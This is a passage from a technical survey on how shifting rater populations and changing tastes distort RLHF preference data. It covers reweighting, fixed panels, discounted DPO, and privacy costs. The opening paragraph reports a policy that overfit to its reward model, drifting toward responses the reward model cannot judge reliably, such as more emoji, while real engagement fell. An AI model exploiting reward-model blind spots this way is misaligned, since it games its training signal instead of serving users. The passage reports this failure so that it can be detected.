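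Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model can't judge reliably. Engagement fell among real users, so it's unlikely that the model had come to suit them better. The gap between the two win rates couldn't rule that out, because a version that suited users better might also do worse on prompts written by staff and contractors. The share of responses with emoji had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, which the team treated as a warning sign.

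Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high value for either, as a warning sign. It tries to keep both below 65% and considers 60% ideal. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and did better in A/B tests, although chance could explain version 15's small rise in breadth. Meta based these limits mainly on one failure, and they apply to its own reward models. A developer with a different reward model would have to find its own limits, and might sometimes reject a version whose win rate was high because it was much better.

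### Keeping an old model in service

To separate a changed audience from a changed model, a developer can keep an old version running for a small, randomly chosen share of users. Suppose approval was 70% last month, when everyone had the old version, and is 74% this month among users of the new one. If the old version now scores 73%, the new version accounts for only one point of the increase, and the other three would have appeared without it.

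A small share may supply too few ratings for this. To measure a 73% approval rate to within one percentage point, a developer needs about 7,600 independent ratings. If users rate one message in a thousand, collecting that many takes 7.6 million messages from the old version. Even then, the margin of error would be as large as the gain in the example, and halving it would take four times as many ratings.

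Arena provides something close to this check, because many of its models stay fixed for months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million votes cast on pairs of unchanging models between May 2023 and August 2024. Instead of choosing a winner, voters could say that both responses were bad. Models improved so much over the period that a typical later model had an expected score of 78% against a typical model from 2023. Even so, voters rejected both responses about as often at the end as at the start. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

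Chen and colleagues conclude that voters' standards rose. Harder questions would also make votes harsher, and Arena's prompts included more mathematics and programming over time. Either way, the result is good evidence that comparisons between two responses can stay steady while people's verdicts on single responses drift. Because the drift was common to all the models, the researchers could correct for it by using other models' battles to estimate how harsh each month's votes were, then removing that effect from the results of the model they were studying.

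Users' ratings of a single old model still in service can't show why those ratings have changed. The users may be different people, or the same people may have become harder to please after trying better models elsewhere.

### Asking the same people again

Developers can use a fixed panel to tell a changed audience from a changed model. They recruit a group of users, show them the same stored pairs of responses every few months and ask which response in each pair they prefer. New users and new model versions can't affect the result, because the panel and the responses stay the same.

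In the noon-and-evening example, three different causes could explain B's rise from 46% to 61%. Suppose the panel has the original mix of 80% work users and 20% leisure users, and everyone answers. With the panel and the ordinary usage log, the developer can distinguish all three:

| Cause of the rise to 61% | Leisure share of users | Leisure share of raters | B's win rate in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
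| Composition shift | 70% | 70% | 46% |
| Response-rate shift | 20% | 70% | 46% |
| Preference change | 20% | 20% | 61% |

Some members of a real panel stop answering, and if those who dislike the product leave first, the panel develops the same problem as the ratings. The Xbox survey had already recorded each person's party, which made it possible to correct for uneven responses. Panel members may also become practised judges who notice faults that ordinary users don't. And a panel recruited in March excludes people who arrive in September, so the developer needs to recruit some new members at regular intervals and report their answers separately.

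### Telling old data from new

Developers often test a reward model on a randomly chosen part of the log it was trained on. The test examples then come from the same weeks as the training examples, and some may be near-copies, as on Arena. A harder and more realistic test is to train on data up to September and test on October. If accuracy is 72% with a random split and 60% with a split by time, using equal amounts of training data, the 12-point difference is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to a month of change. In Meta's data, the September reward model's accuracy dropped by about 15 points on later batches of the same kind.

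A developer can also look for change by training a classifier to predict whether a prompt is old or new. The classifier is trained on half of the prompts, with equal numbers from each period, and tested on the rest. If prompts from the two periods are alike, it will be right about 50% of the time. With 2,000 test prompts, its accuracy would usually fall between 48% and 52% by chance.

Suppose the classifier can recognise leisure requests and has to tell noon prompts from evening ones. Its best rule is to label leisure requests "evening" and work requests "noon", which is right for 80% of noon prompts and 70% of evening ones, or 75% overall. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% on weekdays to 50% on weekends, and the same kind of rule would tell weekday prompts from weekend ones only 57.5% of the time. A shift can therefore matter even when the classifier's score is modest.

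The opposite mistake is easy to make in a very large log. A classifier may reliably identify April prompts because they mention tax returns, even though the tax questions have little effect on the ratings. The developer should check which words the classifier relies on, and should exclude the model's responses from its input so that it can't just detect the new version's style.

A classifier trained only on prompts will also fail to detect a change in taste. If work users ask the same questions but start to prefer warm answers, its accuracy will stay at 50%. To look for this, the developer can train a second classifier on each prompt, the stored pair of responses, and the user's choice. If it is more accurate than one trained on the same data without the choices, people are judging similar material differently.

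### Dividing a change into its parts

Once a developer knows that something has changed, it can calculate how much each change contributed. Let w be a group's share of the raters and a its approval rate, or its win rate for one response, with a prime marking the later period. The total change is exactly

$$A'-A=\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,\frac{a_g+a'_g}{2}\;+\;\sum_g \frac{w_g+w'_g}{2}\,(a'_g-a_g)$$

The left-hand sum is the mix part, which comes from changes in the groups' shares. The right-hand sum is the within-group part, which comes from people in the same group giving different answers.

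In the March noon log, for example, 80% of raters are work users, who prefer B 40% of the time, and 20% are leisure users, who prefer it 70% of the time. By September, the raters are half work users, who now prefer B 44% of the time, and half leisure users, who now prefer it 66% of the time. B's overall win rate has risen from 46% to 55%.

In the usage log, leisure users grew only from 20% to 30% of all users, so the rest of the increase in their share of raters must come from their rating more readily. Averaged over the two months, leisure users prefer B 68% of the time and work users 42%, a gap of 26 points. Each extra percentage point of leisure raters therefore adds 0.26 points to B's win rate.

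| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More leisure users | 10% × 26 | +2.6 points |
| Leisure users rate more readily | 20% × 26 | +5.2 points |
| Work users like B more | 65% × 4 | +2.6 points |
| Leisure users like B less | 35% × −4 | −1.4 points |
| Total | | +9.0 points |

More than half of the nine-point rise comes from a change in which users rate, and changes within the groups account for only 1.2 points. A developer who attributed the whole rise to a growing taste for warm answers would be badly wrong.

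The split between the top two rows depends on the order of the calculation. If the developer accounts for rating habits before the growth in users, having more leisure users adds 3.4 points and readier rating adds 4.4. The two still sum to 7.8, so the order doesn't change the mix part as a whole.

The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose the leisure users from March still prefer B 70% of the time, but half of September's leisure raters are newcomers who prefer it only 62% of the time. The group's average falls to 66%, so the table shows a change of taste although nobody's taste has changed. Dividing leisure users by account age would correctly move those 1.4 points to the mix part.

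## Reweighting and sampling to restore the intended population

Once a developer knows that the mix of raters has changed, it can use statistical methods to restore the mix it wants, though no formula can determine what that mix should be.

### Counting messages, users or future users

Suppose a chatbot has 500 work users, who each send 40 messages a week, and 500 leisure users, who each send 10. As before, work users prefer the warm response B to the terse response A in 40% of comparisons, and leisure users prefer it in 70%. The developer also expects 1,000 more people to join next year, 800 of them leisure users. B's win rate then depends on what the developer counts:

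| What counts equally | Leisure users' share | B's win rate | Policy writes B (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | 20% | 46% | 17% |
| Each current user | 50% | 55% | 88% |
| Each current or expected user | 65% | 59.5% | 98% |

Counting messages is the default because a developer can do it without knowing who sent them. Another good argument for it is that people who use the model all day have the most at stake, since a bad habit in its writing does harm every time it appears. But if leisure users send few messages because they dislike the tone, counting messages gives them little influence over that tone.

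Counting users avoids this problem and gives everyone an equal say. That matters most if raters help decide how a model should behave, and less if they only supply evidence about which responses work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the first view the authority model and argues that representation contributes directly to fairness under it. The paper also distinguishes representative pools, which roughly match the population, from diverse ones, which include a wide range of people. A minority too small to have much influence through numbers alone might still deserve some, like the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. The main objection to counting users is that someone who tried the chatbot once gets as much weight as someone who depends on it.

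Future users arguably should count because the model will affect them too, and because current users don't include anyone whom earlier versions drove away. But the developer has to guess how many people will join and what they will prefer. If the 800 new leisure users preferred B only half the time, B's win rate would be 51.5% instead of 59.5%. The developer should write down its forecast before seeing the results, because it could otherwise adjust the forecast to justify almost any release.

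A company can use different targets for different purposes. For example, it could count messages when it measures speed and count users when it chooses a tone. It could also report each result under several targets. If one version does better under all of them, the company can choose it without deciding which target is right.

### Weighting ratings by group

Suppose the developer decides to count users equally, so each group should have half the influence. Post-stratification averages the ratings within each group, then combines the averages in the target's proportions:

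$$\hat A=\sum_g t_g\,\bar a_g$$

Here t is a group's share of the target population and ā is its average in the log. For the noon log, the corrected average is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%, compared with 46% before.

Weighting each rating produces the same result. The weight is the target share for the rater's group divided by that group's share of the ratings. Work users made 80% of the noon ratings, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Leisure users made 20%, so each of theirs gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

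The developer can use these weights, called importance weights, to train a reward model. Training then minimises a weighted average of the penalties for the logged choices:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Here ω is the weight of choice i and ℓ is its penalty. In the example, B's score minus A's rises from −0.16 to +0.20, and the best policy at β = 0.1 writes B 88% of the time instead of 17%. The weights matter here because both groups send the same prompt.

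Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because a few ratings now carry much of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted ratings that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

For 1,000 noon ratings, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 percentage points to 3.9, a small increase compared with the nine-point error that weighting removes.

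### Many small groups

Two groups are easy to average, but a developer may want to account for many more characteristics. The 168 hours of the week, five languages, three account ages and two kinds of device make 5,040 groups, so 10,000 ratings would give an average of about two ratings per group.

Multilevel regression deals with this by pulling the averages of small groups towards what the rest of the data predict. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

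$$\tilde a_g=\frac{n_g\,\bar a_g+k\,\bar a}{n_g+k}$$

where n is the number of ratings from the group and ā without a subscript is the overall average. The constant k is larger when groups differ less from one another. Suppose k is 20 and the overall average is 55%. A group with five ratings, all for B, gets an estimate of 64% instead of 100%. A group with 500 ratings and an average of 70% barely moves, to 69.4%. The developer then post-stratifies these steadier estimates. Gelman and colleagues used this combination to adjust the Xbox survey.

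Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, apply the same idea to language models. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. In their study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous models at once and said which was better. The analysis gives each model an overall score θ and an adjustment u for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation, then combines them using each group's share c of the census population:

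$$\theta^{\text{pop}}=\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sum_{\text{traits}}\;\sum_{g} c_g\,u_g$$

The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined adjustment for three traits on the same scale as the adjustment for one. Because the adjustments are added together, the researchers need to know only how many people are over 55 and how many are Black, not how many are both. But adding them assumes that age affects preferences in the same way in every ethnic and political group.

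Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Out of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A leaderboard's order could therefore change as the share of older voters grew, even if the models and everyone's tastes stayed the same.

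A census is also only one possible target population. Weighting feedback to match it would give people over 65 much more weight than their 2.7% share of consumer ChatGPT requests in September 2026. That suits a public body choosing a chatbot for all citizens better than a company tuning one for its current customers.

### Correcting for who leaves a rating

In an earlier version of the noon example, work users recorded 1% of their choices and leisure users 3%, which raised B's win rate from 46% to 53%. Inverse-probability weighting undoes this by dividing each recorded choice by the probability q that the user would record it:

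$$\hat A=\frac{\sum_i y_i/q_i}{\sum_i 1/q_i}$$

Here y is 1 if the user chose B and 0 otherwise. Each work user's choice gets a weight of 100 and each leisure user's about 33. The 8 work choices and 6 leisure choices recorded from every 1,000 comparisons then count as 800 and 200, and B's win rate returns to 46%.

If the developer knows each rater's group and has chosen the target shares, it doesn't need inverse weighting. Post-stratifying the raters from 57% work and 43% leisure to half and half corrects for both the mix of users and how often each group rates. Inverse weighting is more useful when the chance of rating depends on many things, such as device, language and conversation length. The developer can train a model on all messages, rated and unrated, to predict which ones get a rating.

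Both methods assume that raters have the same opinions as similar people who stay silent. With thumbs and hearts that is doubtful. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, work users who prefer B are twice as likely to record their choice as those who prefer A, and that leisure users behave the same way:

| | Work users choosing B | Leisure users choosing B | All noon users | Weighted half and half |
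|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preferences | 40% | 70% | 46% | 55% |
| Recorded choices | 57% | 82% | 63% | 70% |

For a target population split half and half, the correct figure is 55%. The figure from the raw log is 8 points too high, and weighting increases the error to 15 points. The developer can't detect the problem from the log, since the weights are moderate and the effective sample size is 71% of the original. To correct the error, the developer would need to know how often people with each opinion submit ratings, but it never sees the opinions of people who don't submit any.

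Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to solve this for signals such as copying a response. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that people copy a response only if they like it and are inclined to act. It trains one small network to estimate how likely users are to like a response and another to estimate how likely they are to act, then uses both to work out how many silent users were probably satisfied.

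The researchers tested it on three public datasets of labelled responses. They hid most of the positive labels at random, with a chance that depended on the true label, and checked how much of the variation in the original labels each reward model could explain:

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Plain inverse weighting | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 15% | 52% |
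| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 59% | 79% |

Plain inverse weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and hardly helped on UltraFeedback, probably because it still treated users' inaction as dislike. ImplicitRM did much better, and its advantage was largest when few satisfied users acted.

These results come from simulated missing feedback, and real missing feedback may be harder to interpret. If 80% of users like a response and 10% of those copy it, the copy rate is 8%. The rate is the same if 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The log alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and the proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct. ImplicitRM also estimates the chance of acting from the prompt and the response, without accounting for the user or the time of day. If evening users copied more readily than noon users, the method could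 wrongly attribute the difference to better responses.

### Missing groups, wrong labels and extreme weights

Weighting can only enlarge the influence of people who have left ratings. The table shows what a half-and-half target requires of 1,000 ratings as leisure users become rarer:

| Leisure ratings | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
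| 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | none possible | – |

With ten leisure ratings, one person changing their mind moves the overall estimate by five percentage points. Developers often cap the weights to prevent this. A cap of 5 would raise the effective sample size from 40 to about 600, but mostly by shifting influence back to work users. Leisure users would have only 9% of the influence instead of half, and B's estimated win rate would be 43% instead of 55%.

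A group that is missing at one hour may be common at another. The developer can fill the gap in the noon log with evening ratings from leisure users if it assumes they want the same things at both times. That assumption seems reasonable for people who use the chatbot to relax, but less so for night-shift workers.

Often the developer doesn't know which group each rater belongs to and has to infer it. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of work users and 80% of leisure users correctly. Half of the noon raters it labels "leisure" are actually work users, because work users far outnumber leisure users at noon. Weighting the labelled groups equally gives B a win rate of 48%. Even with 80% accuracy, the correction covers only about a quarter of the distance from 46% to 55%.

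The adjustment may also leave out the relevant trait, as Gelman and colleagues left out party when they first adjusted the Xbox survey. A chatbot developer could match its raters to the census on age, sex and education and still have too many who like long answers.

### Collecting a better mix

The developer can avoid large weights by collecting ratings in roughly the right proportions from the start. If the concern is time, it can set a quota for each of the week's 168 hours, matched to that hour's share of the target population. For a worldwide product, this probably means setting quotas by local time within each region. Equal quotas would be a mistake for most targets, because a pre-dawn hour with 0.2% of the week's users would supply 0.6% of the ratings, three times its share.

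Hourly quotas control when ratings arrive but not who gives them, so the keenest raters at 3 p.m. may still fill the whole quota for that hour. To reduce this problem, the developer can choose people at random and ask each for a rating at a random time. Here too, the sampling has to match the target population. If the developer in the opening example picks messages at random, four-fifths of the rating requests will go to work users. To count users equally, it should pick a user at random and then one of that user's messages.

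Choosing people at random to ask for feedback doesn't ensure that they answer. If 40% respond and 55% of those prefer B, the share who prefer B among everyone asked could be anywhere from 22% to 82%, depending on what the other 60% think. With an 80% response rate, the range would be 44% to 64%. These ranges allow for the worst cases, and the true share is probably nearer the middle. But when only one person in a thousand presses a feedback button, the answers alone rule out almost nothing. Frequent requests could also annoy people into dismissing them or clicking anything, so a few requests that get careful answers may be more useful than many that are ignored.

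Paid panels have much higher response rates because their members are paid to answer. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for sessions that typically took 15 minutes, so 10,000 comparisons at that rate would cost about £22,500 in pay. They filled quotas for 22 groups, which gave them enough people to analyse even the small groups.

Even if a panel represents the intended population, its conversations may not represent that population's usual requests. The participants chose their own topics, and 71.5% of the conversations involved looking for information, while 2.4% involved technical help. A programmer who spends the day debugging with a chatbot may well use a paid session to ask about football. The developer could instead ask panel members to rate answers to stored prompts from real traffic, but they would be judging answers to other people's questions.

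### Meta's curated conversations

Nie and colleagues describe a three-step process for controlling the mix of conversations used to train Meta's AI characters, a live product. A filter first removes unsafe and private material. A clustering program then discards prompts that closely resemble others. Finally, stratified sampling, which draws a set number of examples from each category, matches the mix to either the original traffic or chosen target levels.

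At least 10% of the selected examples must come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter. No single character may account for more than 3% of the examples. The team also monitors or controls the mix of regions, languages, user purposes, conversation lengths, and prompt quality and difficulty.

These rules deliberately don't count every message equally. If one character had 12% of the traffic, the cap would reduce its share to 3%, and each of its conversations would count less than a quarter as much as a conversation with any other character. Discarding near-duplicates has a similar effect, since a request that thousands of people make may get little more weight than a rare one. Both choices make sense for a model that has to play many characters, but users of the most popular character might object.

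The published list of constraints doesn't include the hour or the day of the week. A selection could have the right languages, purposes and conversation lengths and still come mostly from a weekend. The constraints also don't control which users press the thumbs-up button, because they apply to conversations, most of which go to trained annotators.

The team also collected extra data for users who wrote in Hindi, because the model was replying to them in English. The reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts, so giving existing ratings more weight might have reinforced that preference. The team gathered new comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on failures in live traffic. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because the team made both changes, the result doesn't show how much the new comparisons contributed.

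### Weights for a changed model

Importance weights can also correct for changes in the model's own responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies them to logged comparisons. For a prompt x, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the weight is

$$w=\frac{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_-\mid x)\,P(y_+\succ y_-\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_-\mid x)\,P(y_+\succ y_-\mid x)}$$

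The first factor, P(x), is how often the prompt occurs, and the last is the probability that a rater prefers y₊. Both appear in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and leave only the probabilities of the responses under each policy, which the developer can compute exactly. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two responses, the comparison gets a weight of 4.

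The two factors cancel only because the method assumes the prompts and the raters' preferences haven't changed. If evening raters have replaced noon raters, the last factor differs between the numerator and the denominator. Each logged choice of B would need an extra weight of 61/46, or 1.33, and each choice of A would need 39/54, or 0.72. To calculate these weights, the developer would already have to know that evening raters choose B 61% of the time, which is what it was trying to find out. If it knows the groups, it can use their shares as weights instead, but it can't get that information from the policies' probabilities.

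In one test, the researchers trained a small model to write summaries, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. The share of its summaries that beat the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%.

Reweighting probably accounts for less than half of that gain, because the method also penalizes the policy for moving away from its previous version instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%. The weights were also very mild. The researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. They did this because the probability of a whole response is a product of many small probabilities, so the ratios between two policies can become enormous.

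### Giving groups their share of the training

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. They use PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models that also records the raters' backgrounds. A lottery draws panels of 145 raters who roughly match American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The researchers either train on one panel's ratings and discard the rest, or keep all 1,394 raters and weight each by their chance of selection.

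Their weighted loss also decides whether to count people or ratings:

$$L=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}\right)$$

Here w is rater i's weight and N is the number of comparisons they made. Dividing by N averages each rater's comparisons, so all raters count equally before the weights apply. A rater who made 200 comparisons has no more influence than one with the same weight who made 20.

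A language model then judged the trained models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The model trained on all the raw data lost to the model trained with weights 52.0% of the time and to the model trained on a single panel 61.8% of the time.

The first result is statistically significant but small. It also combines the effects of two changes, since the raw-data model had neither the demographic weights nor the equal vote per person. The larger gain is harder to attribute to representation. Weighting by the chance of selection gives the same loss as averaging over all possible panels, so the two methods should do about equally well if representation were the whole explanation. The panel the lottery happened to draw may have suited the test, or the model may have learned more from repeated training on a smaller dataset. The researchers also checked whether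 larger changes to the model's parameters explained the result, and the methods ranked in the same order with shorter training.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the study. The panel matched the United States on seven traits, but nationality wasn't one of them.

Some methods train a separate reward model for each group and then improve the policy for whichever group it serves worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that this works poorly when the worst-served group is a small minority, because its reward model has little data. Their method learns what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings. Like multilevel regression, it lets a small group benefit from the data of larger ones. It improved win rates by up to 20%.

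Even with perfect weights, ordinary training can still turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a policy that writes each response roughly as often as people rank it first. It needs no group labels. For each response, the method finds its lowest win rate u against any alternative, then sets

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

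Raters who like a response best choose it in every comparison, so their share of all raters can't exceed u, the response's lowest win rate. In the earlier example with three responses, 60% of raters ranked terse A first and 40% ranked warm B first, but the reward model scored B highest. The lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for chatty C, so this policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40%.

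This proportional policy is much less sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. With only A and B, it would write B 46% of the time after training on the noon log and 61% after the evening log, while the standard method at β = 0.1 went from 17% to 99%. The proportional policy still depends on who rates, so a developer who wants the 55% that corresponds to equal groups also needs weights.

When Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, its choices beat a randomly chosen film less often than those of standard training (60% versus 78% of the time). Exact proportionality is also impossible in general, because the comparisons don't fully determine how many people rank each option first.

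Mixing styles at random seems a poor compromise for a chatbot's tone. If work and leisure users are equally common, a policy that writes B 55% of the time gives a random user the response they prefer in 50.5% of cases, while always writing B does so in 55%. If the developer could tell the two groups apart, giving A to work users and B to leisure users would satisfy 65%.

### The privacy cost

Knowing who is using or rating a model requires collecting personal information. PRISM's participants agreed to share their backgrounds with researchers, but most chatbot users haven't, and they might not want a company to record their religion to weight their ratings. Sana and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse, and identified raters by number instead of name.

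Removing names gives limited protection when a record contains many traits. Seven traits with four categories each make 16,384 combinations. That is far more than PRISM's 1,394 raters, and many of them could be the only person with their combination. Someone who knew a rater's age, job, religion and marital status might be able to pick out their conversations.

Developers can reduce the privacy risk by using information they already hold, such as language, local hour and account age, though these predict a person's taste less well than the preferences that person states. They can also calculate the weights in a separate system and send only the weights, not the traits, to the team that trains the model. Meta's pipeline removes identifying details before annotation and training, so a company with a similar system would have to calculate any weights that depend on those details before removing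 them. A weight can still reveal a trait when few people share it. If only ten leisure users left ratings and each received a weight of 50, that weight would show that a rating came from one of them.

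## Forgetting old feedback and modelling time directly

Group weights can correct for a change in who rates, provided the developer knows which groups matter. They don't help when people within a group have changed their minds. A simpler approach is to give old feedback less weight or discard it, which requires only a date on each rating.

Old ratings may reflect tastes people no longer have, while recent ratings are few and come from whoever used the product lately. Suppose the share of users who prefer the warm response B rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and users record 100 comparisons a day. An average over the last N days reflects tastes from about N/2 days ago, so it underestimates the current share by about 0.05N points. Its sampling error is typically about 5/√N points.

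| Days of feedback used | Error from outdated tastes | Typical chance error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 17 | 0.85 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

A window of seventeen days is about the best choice here. With 10,000 comparisons a day, the best window would be less than four days, because chance error would hardly matter. But the calculation assumes that tastes move steadily in one direction, and a window that short can't cover a whole week, so a developer with a lot of feedback can end up with a window that falls mostly on a weekend.

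### How quickly models age

The clearest figures on ageing come from music and podcasts. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study using Spotify data, trained a recommender on the listening histories of roughly 10,000 users up to 1 January 2022. It measured how well the model predicted what people played later, giving more credit when the model ranked the right item near the top of its list.

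| Time since training | Accuracy relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% |
| 1 month | 92% |
| 1 year | 88% |
| 3 years | 69% |

The model lost eight points in the first month and only four more over the rest of the year, so a steady change in taste can't fully explain the decline. New releases could explain some of the early loss, as could the end of the Christmas holidays, since the training data stopped on New Year's Day. The study lists seasons, listening context, new releases and lasting changes in taste as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects. Chatbot raters judge responses instead of choosing from a catalogue, so their feedback may become outdated at a very different rate.

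Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy without discarding the old data. Every six months, the researchers added a fifth of the new listening histories to the existing training set. A random fifth recovered 38% of the accuracy lost after one year, compared with full retraining. A fifth chosen partly for its resemblance to the latest month and partly for variety recovered 72%. In a related comparison, mixing the histories most and least like the latest month worked better than using only the most similar ones.

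*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) found similar ageing in a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Without retraining, its accuracy declined gradually over 52 weeks. With quarterly retraining, its accuracy jumped after each update.

The nearest evidence for chatbots is Meta's A/B test of fresh and older training prompts, in which the fresh prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6%. Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to the fresh prompts being closer to the current policy. Their training improves only the next reply and keeps the earlier conversation fixed, so it should work best on conversations like those the current model has. A change in users or their interests could also have contributed.

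Nie and colleagues don't give the age of the older prompts or a margin of error for this test. The gain is larger than the margin of error in any of their eight release tests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test compared prompts, not ratings, so it doesn't show that old judgements had become wrong. Meta kept the old annotations for its reward models as new ones arrived, and the models still did well on the old batches.

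### Discounting old comparisons

If old judgements really have become wrong, the developer can reduce their weight gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, first posted in July 2024, introduced what they describe as the first method for training language models on a fixed set of comparisons while allowing for changing preferences. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on time:

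$$P_t(B \text{ preferred to } A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B(t)-r_A(t))}}$$

The method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best attainable policy to express a response's score through the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

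The constant is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their scores. Training can then adjust the policy directly to make the logged choices more probable. Non-stationary DPO multiplies the penalty for each choice by a discount:

$$L=\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i$$

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for choice i, t is the time step when the user made it, and T is the present. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a choice from the latest step has a weight of 1 and one from 50 steps earlier has about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

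The discount reduces the effective sample size. With equal feedback at every step and a long record, the effective sample size is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) steps of feedback, or 39 steps for a discount of 0.95 and only three for a discount of 0.5.

Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Let V be the total distance that the best weights move over the whole period, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected reward that the trained policy gives up, compared with the best policy for the present, is at most about

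$$d\,\sqrt{V}\;n^{-1/4}$$

when the developer sets γ to 1 − √(V/(dT)). The change can be sudden or gradual, provided the developer knows a limit on its total size. If that total stays fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The usual rate without drift would need only four times as much. The proof also requires some feedback at every time step, and assumes that the mix of prompts doesn't change.

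The researchers then trained Llama 2, a small open model, on three datasets with simulated preference drift over 100 time steps. In one, the preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO predicted over 60% of preferences correctly at the next time step, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. In the other two, the labels changed from one automated judge's preferences to another's, and non-stationary DPO's advantage was up to 20 points when most labels had reversed shortly before the test.

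On data without drift, the discounted method did as well as ordinary DPO. This suggests that discounting did little harm with 10,000 comparisons, though it might do more with a few hundred. None of the experiments tested a preference that changed and then changed back.

### A change of mind or a slip

Discounting treats a person's latest answer as the best guide to what they want now. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions within and across sessions over up to two weeks. Among the 404 people with valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question differed from the person's usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. People were less consistent when the choice was harder.

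Some participants seemed to change how they decided, for example by considering fewer factors, while others seemed to answer less predictably. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow considered changes of mind but ignore those caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. The system often can't distinguish between the two from the choices alone.

If someone gives an unrepresentative answer 10% of the time, a system that uses only their latest answer will be wrong 10% of the time. If the slips are independent, a majority vote over their last five answers will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Kidney allocation differs greatly from choosing a chatbot's tone, but heavily discounting older answers would give slips more influence in both.

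### Forgetting only where predictions fail

A uniform discount also discards information about people whose tastes haven't changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a more selective method. Its system chooses one of several candidate responses for each user and receives a rating only for that one. A small network predicts the ratings, while the language models that wrote the candidates stay the same.

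For each user u, the system keeps a running average e of its prediction errors:

$$e_u\leftarrow 0.3\,e_u+0.7\,|r-\hat r|$$

Here r is the actual rating and r̂ the predicted one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The system picks the response with the highest value of r̂ + c·e·σ, where σ is its uncertainty about that response and c is a constant. It therefore experiments more with users whose ratings it has predicted badly.

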